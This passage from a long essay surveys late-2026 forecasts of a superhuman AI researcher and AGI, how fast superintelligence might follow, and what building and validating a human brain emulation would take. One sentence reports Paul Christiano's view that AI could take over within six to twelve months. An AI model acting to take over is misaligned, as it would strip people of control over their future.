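In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly but added a new method. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. At the time of the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

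By 10 November every author expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the probabilities they gave for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. They reached these forecasts by weighing several extrapolations.

| Method | What it extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate at which AI is getting better at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
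| Labour uplift | The exponential growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software progress that keeps accelerating without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
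| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

"Research taste" is a researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Model usually assumes that AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations, measured across human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If progress now runs at twice that pace, the gain takes six months. An AI that began level with the median researcher would by then match the best of about 700 researchers. This simple extrapolation holds the recent pace constant, although automation would probably raise it.

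The method based on index points gives two dates because it is unclear how long AI has been helping. The date is December 2027 if the staff's reported speed-ups are accurate, and July 2027 if all of AI's acceleration has come in the past twelve months.

The filtered model runs the existing simulation with many combinations of assumptions and keeps only the runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration. Half of those runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moves the dates later, because the surviving runs speed up less steeply. This is a reasonable way to update a model, but the surviving runs had a very low probability in the model in August. Its developers looked for the reason it had failed but reached no firm conclusion. If it failed because its structure is wrong, filtering its runs doesn't repair it.

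The broad agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their inputs come largely from one company and an error in METR's estimate would move several of them in the same direction. The methods that hold the recent pace constant may underestimate the pace of future progress, while the one that relies on staff reports may overestimate it.

Every date in the table assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause, and has published a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In September, Dario Amodei also called for the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa. A serious slowdown would make the November dates too early.

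### Why other forecasts are slower

Some people who accept most of METR's findings still expect transformative AI to take longer. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

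The slowest prominent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. If one includes the experts' 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, AGI does not become more likely than not until the late 2050s.

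| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50 per cent in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
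| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

The gap between 2027 and 2050 partly reflects different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to excel at only one occupation, and might exist inside one company without anybody else using it. LEAP's AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. The panel's forecasts also allow for regulation, war or a deliberate slowdown, whereas the AI Futures Project leaves out the possibility of a slowdown.

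TED-AI is a fairer comparison, since it covers nearly all cognitive work. It even demands more skill, because matching the best experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile. Going from TED-AI to LEAP's definition might take several more years, for prices to fall and the panel to be convinced, but it could hardly take twenty.

New evidence explains even less of the gap. The panel answered about six months before METR's report, but the AI Futures Project already forecast much earlier dates at the time. The date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher moved by only a year or two between August and November. A new LEAP survey would probably show earlier dates, but a median in the 2020s would be surprising.

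The larger disagreement is about how well AI's performance on tests and in AI research predicts its performance on other work. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's view does not depend on slower gains on benchmarks, because he considers benchmarks a poorer guide to human-level AI. Some evidence from inside AI companies supports him. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success on benchmarks and in real work. The length extrapolated from benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times what Google measured. The gap had also grown since June. AI is improving at real work too, but at a rate that would put the later milestones much further off.

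### How earlier forecasts fared

The panel's record on short-range questions gives some reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does. Experts in the spring survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, despite its reputation for being extreme, as events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it predicted.

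Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. He had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

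Most of these misses concern benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now. The LEAP definition of AGI depends on performance across the whole economy, where forecasters have made fewer mistakes. His scores are therefore strong evidence against slow forecasts of AI research, but weaker evidence against other slow forecasts.

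### From automated research to superintelligence

If humanity's values become fixed when superintelligence arrives, and brain emulation needs help from advanced AI, then somebody would have to build, check and consult emulated people roughly between the automation of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. The length of that period depends on whether advances in AI can speed up further advances.

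Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, adding to the total research effort and producing still more capable AI. The question is whether each turn of the loop is faster than the last when the number of chips stays the same. Suppose the next doubling of capability takes six months. If every later doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, any number of doublings will take less than 20 months in total. If every later doubling takes 30 per cent longer, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

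Tom Davidson's toy model covers the accelerating case, known as a software-only singularity. Lifland and colleagues report that the model puts superintelligence about a year after November 2026. That year includes the remaining progress to a superhuman AI researcher, so superintelligence would arrive only some months after research is automated. Cotra also writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

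Davidson considers the accelerating case more likely since METR's report, but far from certain. The clearest change is in the first stage of the loop, where modest gains on the capabilities index seem to have produced much more research labour. He is less sure that labour can keep substituting for computing power. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may work only in larger models, so discovering them would require more computing power. Davidson thinks the evidence "could still go either way", and that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without a runaway loop.

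The AI Futures Project's own figures suggest a short interval between a superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the project's median for TED-AI as July 2027. That is five months after the filtered model's median for a superhuman AI researcher, though the gap between two medians is only a rough guide. When Brendan Halstead adjusted the August forecasts by hand, he gave a 25 per cent chance that getting from an Automated Coder to TED-AI would take at least six months however fast the model ran, to allow for steps that must happen in sequence.

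A longer interval is likely if some research skills are much harder to train than others. In ronbodkin's version of the model, AI quickly learns to predict whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale, because researchers can test that with few resources. It is slower to learn whether an improved score reflects something people want, because that takes evidence from real use. If this second skill improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year instead of 3, the model's date for TED-AI moves from June 2027 to February 2029. Tadepalli similarly objects that METR's findings on AI's effect on AI research do not show that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master medicine, law or politics, where useful data may be slow to collect.

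By these estimates, the interval could last from a few months to about two years, with no firm upper limit if data or chips become scarce. If it lasts one year and emulated people think a thousand times faster than real time, three centuries of deliberation would take nearly four months. That would leave about eight months to finish building the first emulation and check it against a living person. This assumes that the AI could help from the start, but a superhuman AI researcher might not be good at neuroscience.

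The deadline for settling humanity's long-term values could also come before superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that humanity will pass a point of no return during 2027.

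## What must be built before a human mind can be emulated

If superintelligence follows the automation of AI research within only a year or two, emulated people could take part in that period's decisions only if most of the work of building them was already done or could be done very quickly. Most of it has not been done. A project would have to map a human brain down to its synapses, turn the map into a model that runs and learns, and check that the model reasons as a person would. Mapping methods already work on insects, so the main difficulty in mapping a human brain is scale. Nobody yet knows how to build a model that learns as a brain does, even for a worm, and learning is also the hardest part to check.

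### Mapping the tissue

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Distinguishing neighbouring synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. The best scans of living human brains resolve about a tenth of a millimetre, which is several thousand times too coarse, so the only workable methods destroy the brain.

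A cubic millimetre of brain tissue contains 10¹⁵ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, if each measures 10 nanometres on a side. The fastest electron microscopes record up to about 200 million voxels a second, so one running continuously would image about 6.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, a mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, would take about 80 years. A human brain is 2,400 times as large and would take one microscope about 190,000 years, or a thousand microscopes nearly two centuries.

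The mouse figure is a projection, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. It is close to a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, cited by Schons (2026) in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Completed work has gone far more slowly. The largest complete map so far, published by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. According to the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, seven microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres. At that pace a mouse brain would take about 46,000 microscope-years. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because fly neurons are thinner than mouse neurons and need finer imaging, but the mouse projection still depends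 on microscopes that image nearly 600 times as much tissue in a year.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that researchers can image it without an electron microscope. They soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue evenly to 16 to 24 times its original width. A light microscope cannot normally resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but it can see synapses in tissue expanded this much. A human brain stretched sixteenfold in every direction would fill about five cubic metres, so a project would cut it into small blocks and expand each one separately.

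The most detailed version of the technique, LICONN, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than with electron microscopy. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast but too coarsely to trace every neuron. If someone could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

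| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy as used for the male fly | 0.011 mm³ | 46,000 microscope-years | 110 million microscope-years |
| Fastest electron microscopy | 6.3 mm³ | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at fine resolution | 1.3 mm³ | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at fine resolution with the faster optics | 75 mm³ | 7 | 16,000 |

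The machine described in the last row does not exist. Laboratories have imaged whole mouse brains quickly at low resolution and tiny pieces of cortex slowly at high resolution, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, but nobody has combined that speed and resolution on the same tissue. One likely obstacle is that expansion spreads the same fluorescent dye through thousands of times the volume, so each voxel is dimmer and the camera may need longer to record it.

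Expansion also lets researchers label particular proteins, which could matter more than its speed. Electron microscopes produce grey images in which different receptor proteins look alike, although those proteins help determine how strongly a synapse acts on a neuron. Expanded tissue can take up fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins. Each pass of the microscope shows perhaps four to six proteins, so mapping 20 would take about four passes and raise the scanning time from 16,000 microscope-years to 64,000. Schons warns that hundreds of such labels might prove necessary. Since scanning destroys the brain, researchers could not go back if they had stained for the wrong proteins. They would want to finish at least one mouse, and probably several, before a human.

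### Tracing the neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain at this resolution would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data. The best compression so far would reduce that to roughly 20 exabytes. Software then has to group the outlines in the images by cell. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and a merger can give a cell hundreds of connections it never had.

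People have to find and repair these errors, and until recently this was the most expensive part of the work. The 2022 review *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* describes how better software had cut the proofreading for the central part of a fly's brain, about 40,000 neurons, from about 2,000 person-years to about 30. The male fly map took an estimated 44 person-years for 166,691 neurons, or about half an hour each. A mouse neuron has far more branches and can take 40 hours or more, according to Schons. At that rate, a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about one and a half million working years. The Wellcome Trust therefore expected proofreading to cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the imaging.

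Google Research's PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading with a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. When the tracing software considers joining two fragments, the network scores whether the result has the shape of a real neuron. Schons reports that it cuts proofreading about eightyfold, to a rate of 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that is an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would still take about 4,000 working years, and a human brain about ten million. A human connectome therefore needs tracing that is thousands of times better still, or good enough that most of it needs no checking. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that training on artificial neurons has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate.

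E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. It gives each neuron a random combination of proteins that antibodies can later stain, which serves as the cell's barcode. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, give about a million combinations. Software can then match two fragments of the same neuron even where the image between them is damaged. The neurons have to make these proteins themselves, so a person would need to receive the barcode genes while still alive, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer but little compared with the scan itself.

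Software also has to find the synapses, and even a "complete connectome" contains many errors. In the male fly, about 18 per cent of the connections the software detected were false, and it missed about 19 per cent of the real ones. These errors may not matter much in a fly, where many synapses often join the same two neurons. But most connected pairs of neurons in the human cortex share only one synapse, so a mistake there removes a real connection or adds a false one. Nobody knows how many such mistakes a person's memories could survive.

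### From a map to a running model

A connectome lists the connections between neurons, but a model must also specify how each neuron responds to its inputs. The simplest rule in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Incoming signals push the neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, the voltage follows τ dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + input, where V is the voltage, V₀ its resting level and τ the time over which a disturbance fades.

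Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises 10 millivolts above rest, and each synapse adds half a millivolt. A neighbour that connects to it through 12 synapses adds 6 millivolts, so two such neighbours firing together add 12 and make it fire. If the second fires one membrane time constant (τ) after the first, the first contribution has faded to about 2.2 millivolts. The total is then only 8.2, and the neuron does not fire. The model's output therefore depends on the timing of signals as well as their number. The map supplies most of what the model needs, because the number of synapses sets the strength of a connection and the neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits.

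The branches of a real neuron process signals before they reach the cell body, its many kinds of ion channel respond at different speeds, and hormones and other chemicals change how whole brain regions behave. Detailed models can represent much of this, but they need hundreds to millions of parameters for a single neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues consider which details a faithful emulation needs to be a central open question. The answer affects the scan as well as the model, because the microscopes must capture whatever the model requires.

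Recordings from living brains could determine many of the parameters, but nobody can record enough. Schons notes that the most complete recording of an adult animal covers half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* for a few minutes. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements each second. The largest optical recordings sample a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. That produces 20 million measurements each second, about 860,000 times too few. The shortfall is partly physical, since light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage whatever they pass through.

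The usual plan is to record neurons' activity in small animals, map the same animals' brains, learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, and apply that rule to human tissue that researchers can only map. An article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, likewise predicts that scientists will have to infer what some neurons do from the brain's structure. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly neglected. It works only if a rule learned in fish or flies also holds in the human cortex, which has cell types those animals lack.

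### Synapses that change

Everything so far concerns what a brain does within a few seconds. Deliberation also needs plasticity, which runs on several timescales.

| Process | Time it takes | What researchers have | What an emulation would lack without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons respond to their inputs | Milliseconds to seconds | Equations that experiments have supported for decades | All behaviour |
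| Synapses briefly strengthen or tire | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Working models | Realistic timing |
| Synapses strengthen or weaken for longer | Minutes to hours | Formulas that fit laboratory stimulation but may not fit natural activity | Lasting memories |
| Synapses grow and disappear | Days to weeks | Little that a model could use | Much of the change that lasts for months or years |

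Most existing models stop after the second row, so their synapses are effectively frozen. An emulated philosopher of this kind could consider a good objection, and perhaps answer it, while her neural activity lasted. Once the activity faded, the model would be the same as before, and she would have no memory of the objection. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, could follow a conversation and then forget that it had taken place. He could still acquire some new skills, which a fully frozen emulation could not. Even if the philosopher ran for a subjective century, she could not build on her earlier conversations.

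An emulated philosopher who lost her thread every few minutes could keep notes, much as language models with frozen parameters reason for hours by rereading their own text. But a language model can take in many pages at once, while a person reads a few hundred words a minute and relies on memory to connect the top of the page with the bottom. She would spend most of her time catching up. She could also read in her notes that she had accepted an argument, but this might not change what she cares about or finds obvious, which a long reflection is supposed to revise.

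Small errors in the rules for learning could make an emulation drift from the person it copies, and there is some medical evidence for this. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment thought tolerates a lot of damage. Learning and mood seem much easier to disrupt. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, lost sleep disrupts their storage, and one changed amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects thinking.

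Measuring the rules by which synapses change is difficult because the microscopes that resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so they can't image the same synapse twice. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, fix them after a set time and examine the result, though this would show only each neuron's final state. At perhaps $30 to $100 each, a million measurements would cost something like $100 million, and a hundred million would cost several billion. It isn't clear which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

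There has been some progress in animals. A Columbia University team that included Google researchers mapped part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, which predicts and cancels the electrical signals the fish itself produces. By combining the map with other data, the team built what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The circuit learns one kind of prediction, while human memory and judgement involve many regions that learn in different ways. The result is therefore encouraging mainly because it shows that a static map can help explain learning.

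### What researchers have emulated so far

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. On their scale, a network that never changes counts as a pure simulation, and a minimal emulation must include synapses that grow and disappear. No model of an animal brain has met that minimum standard.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Running model |
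|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete in ten individuals | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete in both sexes | Responses such as feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Particular circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, only partly proofread | A piece of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons |
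| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

The human entry in the last column is less advanced than it looks. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but they had no human connectome. Schons explains that they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers' brains and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation tested the computers more than it tested any theory of the brain.

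Nobody has emulated the worm C. elegans, although biologists published its wiring in 1986. BAAIWorm, among the most advanced attempts, places a model of the nervous system in a simulated body and reproduces basic movement, but its synapses don't change and it doesn't represent any particular worm. Part of the reason is that worms are hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. A shortage of data about how neurons behave can therefore hold back emulation of even a tiny, fully mapped brain, and a human connectome would leave the same gap on a much larger scale.

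The best evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour comes from flies. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps a female fly's brain, with around 130 million synapses. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons as sugar would, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. The firing resembled recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced the circuit for grooming. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent during these tests, and that the model could not fly, court or learn.

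In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a virtual body. Andregg (2026) announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and claimed 91 per cent behavioural accuracy. Two days later Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the system in more detail but did not include that figure. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and the activity of a few output neurons becomes simple commands such as turn, speed up, groom or eat. Separate controllers, which the team had trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. The system uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. The model's visual activity has little effect on what the virtual fly does, and Eon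 acknowledges that learning, plasticity and hormones are largely missing.

When the virtual fly walks towards food, the brain model chooses roughly where to go and the controllers produce the walking movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu conceding that Eon's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with this much built-in skill could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had been testing a similar idea. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between them, and got the combination to walk. The experiment shows that lifelike walking is no evidence for the brain model behind it, though it doesn't discredit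 the 2024 model, which researchers had compared with recordings from real neurons.

The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, in which many local circuits share control of behaviour. The male fly map of September 2026 also includes the nerve cord. Modellers could use these maps to replace some of the trained controllers with the fly's own circuits, which would make the model's behaviour a better test of the wiring. The findings suggest that an emulated person would need a good model of the spinal cord and body, or a convincing substitute for the signals they send to the brain.

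The zebrafish may become the most useful animal for testing whether a brain's activity can be predicted from its wiring, because a larva is transparent and its brain is small enough to record and map in the same individual. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. The work took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In 2025 the team released the recordings as ZAPBench, a test of how well models predict the fish's next activity, and by September 2026 it had added a preliminary dataset with both activity and wiring. A model that could predict the activity from the wiring would support the plan of inferring function from structure. However, the fish was a larva and the recording was short, so the data can reveal little about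 learning over days.

### Digital twins

Several better-funded projects have names that suggest emulation but have other aims. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that Stanford plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team will combine MRI that resolves about a millimetre with magnetic sensors that resolve about a millisecond, while volunteers watch, listen, remember and describe. The model is meant to predict how a brain would respond to something new.

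A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains around 16,000 neurons, and an MRI voxel of that size combines their activity into one signal. An enormous number of different wirings would produce the same signal. The Stanford team hopes that fitting the model to several kinds of data at once will produce a finer picture, as good as one from electrodes inside the brain. Recordings from surgical patients who already have electrodes implanted could test this. Even if the approach works, better predictions of brain activity would not show which synapse holds a particular memory.

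Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, describes an earlier Stanford model that predicts how individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. The model has the resolution that the human project lacks, but it covers only one part of the brain and one kind of task. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses "digital twin" only for a model of a specific person that keeps updating as new measurements come in. Such a model would be closer to a personal emulation, although its fidelity would depend on how much anyone can measure in a living brain.

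Neuroscientists disagree about whether an AI that predicts brain activity also helps to show how the brain works. Brunton and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports. Good prediction may be enough for medicine, but no data exist on how a person thinks about one question for longer than anyone has lived.

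### A human brain or a particular person's

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic rather than the specific, trusted people that deliberation may call for, because researchers will need to combine data from many individuals to cover everything a model requires. But two people who each remember their grandmother's kitchen store the memory in different synapses, so an average of their brains would contain neither memory. Language, moral education and everything else people learn would be lost in the same way. A generic adult brain might be able to learn a language but not know one. Someone would then have to bring it up, which would add a couple of decades at human speed.

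A better compromise would combine one person's complete wiring with general rules for how each type of neuron behaves. Most of what distinguishes people probably lies in their wiring, and the rules could come from experiments on many animals and cells. Such an emulation might keep the person's memories. It would be less certain to keep their temperament, because genes and body chemistry influence how each person learns and feels, and rules averaged over a population would leave out those differences.

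### Checking that it still thinks like a person

C in the timing condition is the calendar time needed to check the emulation. Checking is difficult because the destructive scan kills the original person, so nobody can put the same question to both. The testers would have to rely on recordings, interviews and tests from before the scan, the memories of friends, and comparisons with other living people.

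Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a model should match the living animal's behaviour and also the patterns and sequences in which its neurons fire, both during a task and at rest. Checking this is becoming feasible in small animals. In humans, the available recordings cover a few thousand of 86 billion neurons, so most of the comparison of neural activity would have to rely on whatever rules had already worked in animals. Carboncopies is also developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to compare methods, and Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

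Experiments on mice could test memory fairly directly. Researchers could teach a mouse a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation knows the way. To test learning, they could give emulated and living mice the same new maze and compare how quickly they improve. The living mice could run their mazes years in advance, so their tests would not add to C.

Slow drift is harder to find. Suppose an emulation has a small chance each subjective year of becoming seriously unlike its original. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent a year would therefore take about 300 trouble-free subjective years. Ten copies would accumulate these in six calendar years at five times human speed, or in about eleven days at 1,000 times human speed. Running more copies shortens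 the test if failures strike at random, but not if a fault appears only after 50 years of accumulated small errors. Some copy must then run for all 50 subjective years, which takes ten calendar years at five times human speed.

Deliberation creates a further problem, because the emulations are supposed to change their minds. If an emulated person gives up a lifelong belief after 30 years of thought, the cause could be a good argument or a badly modelled synapse, and a person whose brain was malfunctioning might still give articulate reasons. To separate the two, testers could run some copies through the deliberation and leave others to live ordinary lives. If both groups drifted towards the same view, the model would be the more likely cause. Testers could also check whether memory, mood and reasoning on unrelated subjects had stayed normal. These tests would catch many faults, but not one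 that affected only moral judgement.

Mice do not reason about values, so they cannot be used to test moral reasoning in an emulation. The first long test would have to use an emulated human, and so could not begin before B.

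## Forecasts of human brain emulation without transformative AI

People have tried to forecast B, the date when a faithful emulation of a human brain first runs, by simulating progress in the necessary technologies, asking neuroscientists, and estimating the cost of a research programme. The central dates of these forecasts range from the late 2040s to 2125. Most of the forecasts assume, explicitly or implicitly, that neuroscience gets no help from transformative AI.

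### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated the arrival of emulation 100,000 times, drawing every uncertain quantity at random in each run to produce a distribution of arrival dates. In each run, emulation arrives once a project can afford the computer it needs, can scan a whole human brain in enough detail, and has enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

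To estimate when the hardware will be ready, Sandberg first randomly draws the level of biological detail an emulation needs, from a distribution centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. This level determines the computing power required. He then draws a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing prices. Each path is an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of historical data, so computing power per dollar grows exponentially for a while and then levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing power to run one emulation at human speed.

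Sandberg assumes that scanning research begins at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes ten years, give or take ten, roughly as long as the Human Genome Project took. He assumes that neuroscience research begins on the same date, but gives its duration a standard deviation of 30 years because he considers it the hardest part to estimate.

Suppose that in one run the price of computing meets the budget in 2058, research begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 25. Scanning is then ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, but emulation isn't possible until the hardware is ready in 2058. Because emulation requires all three technologies, it is unlikely to arrive early. If each had an even chance of being ready by 2050, and the dates were independent, the chance that all three were ready by then would be one in eight.

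Among the runs that reached emulation, a quarter did so before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 per cent did so before 2040. These figures exclude the 20 per cent of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. Counting those runs, the chance of emulation doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2072. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

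Sandberg warned that the results mostly recombine his own guesses. The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the predicted date changes.

### Changing the hardware data

Sandberg did this himself with the price of computing. An earlier version of the model used data the economist William Nordhaus compiled in 2001 and gave a median date of 2059. The version with the 2064 median uses a dataset Koh and Magee published in 2006. Sandberg also tried a pure exponential curve, in which computing keeps getting cheaper forever.

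| Hardware data | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates | Runs that never succeed | Runs in which hardware comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% | 32% |
| Koh and Magee, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% | 56% |
| Pure exponential curve | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None | Most |

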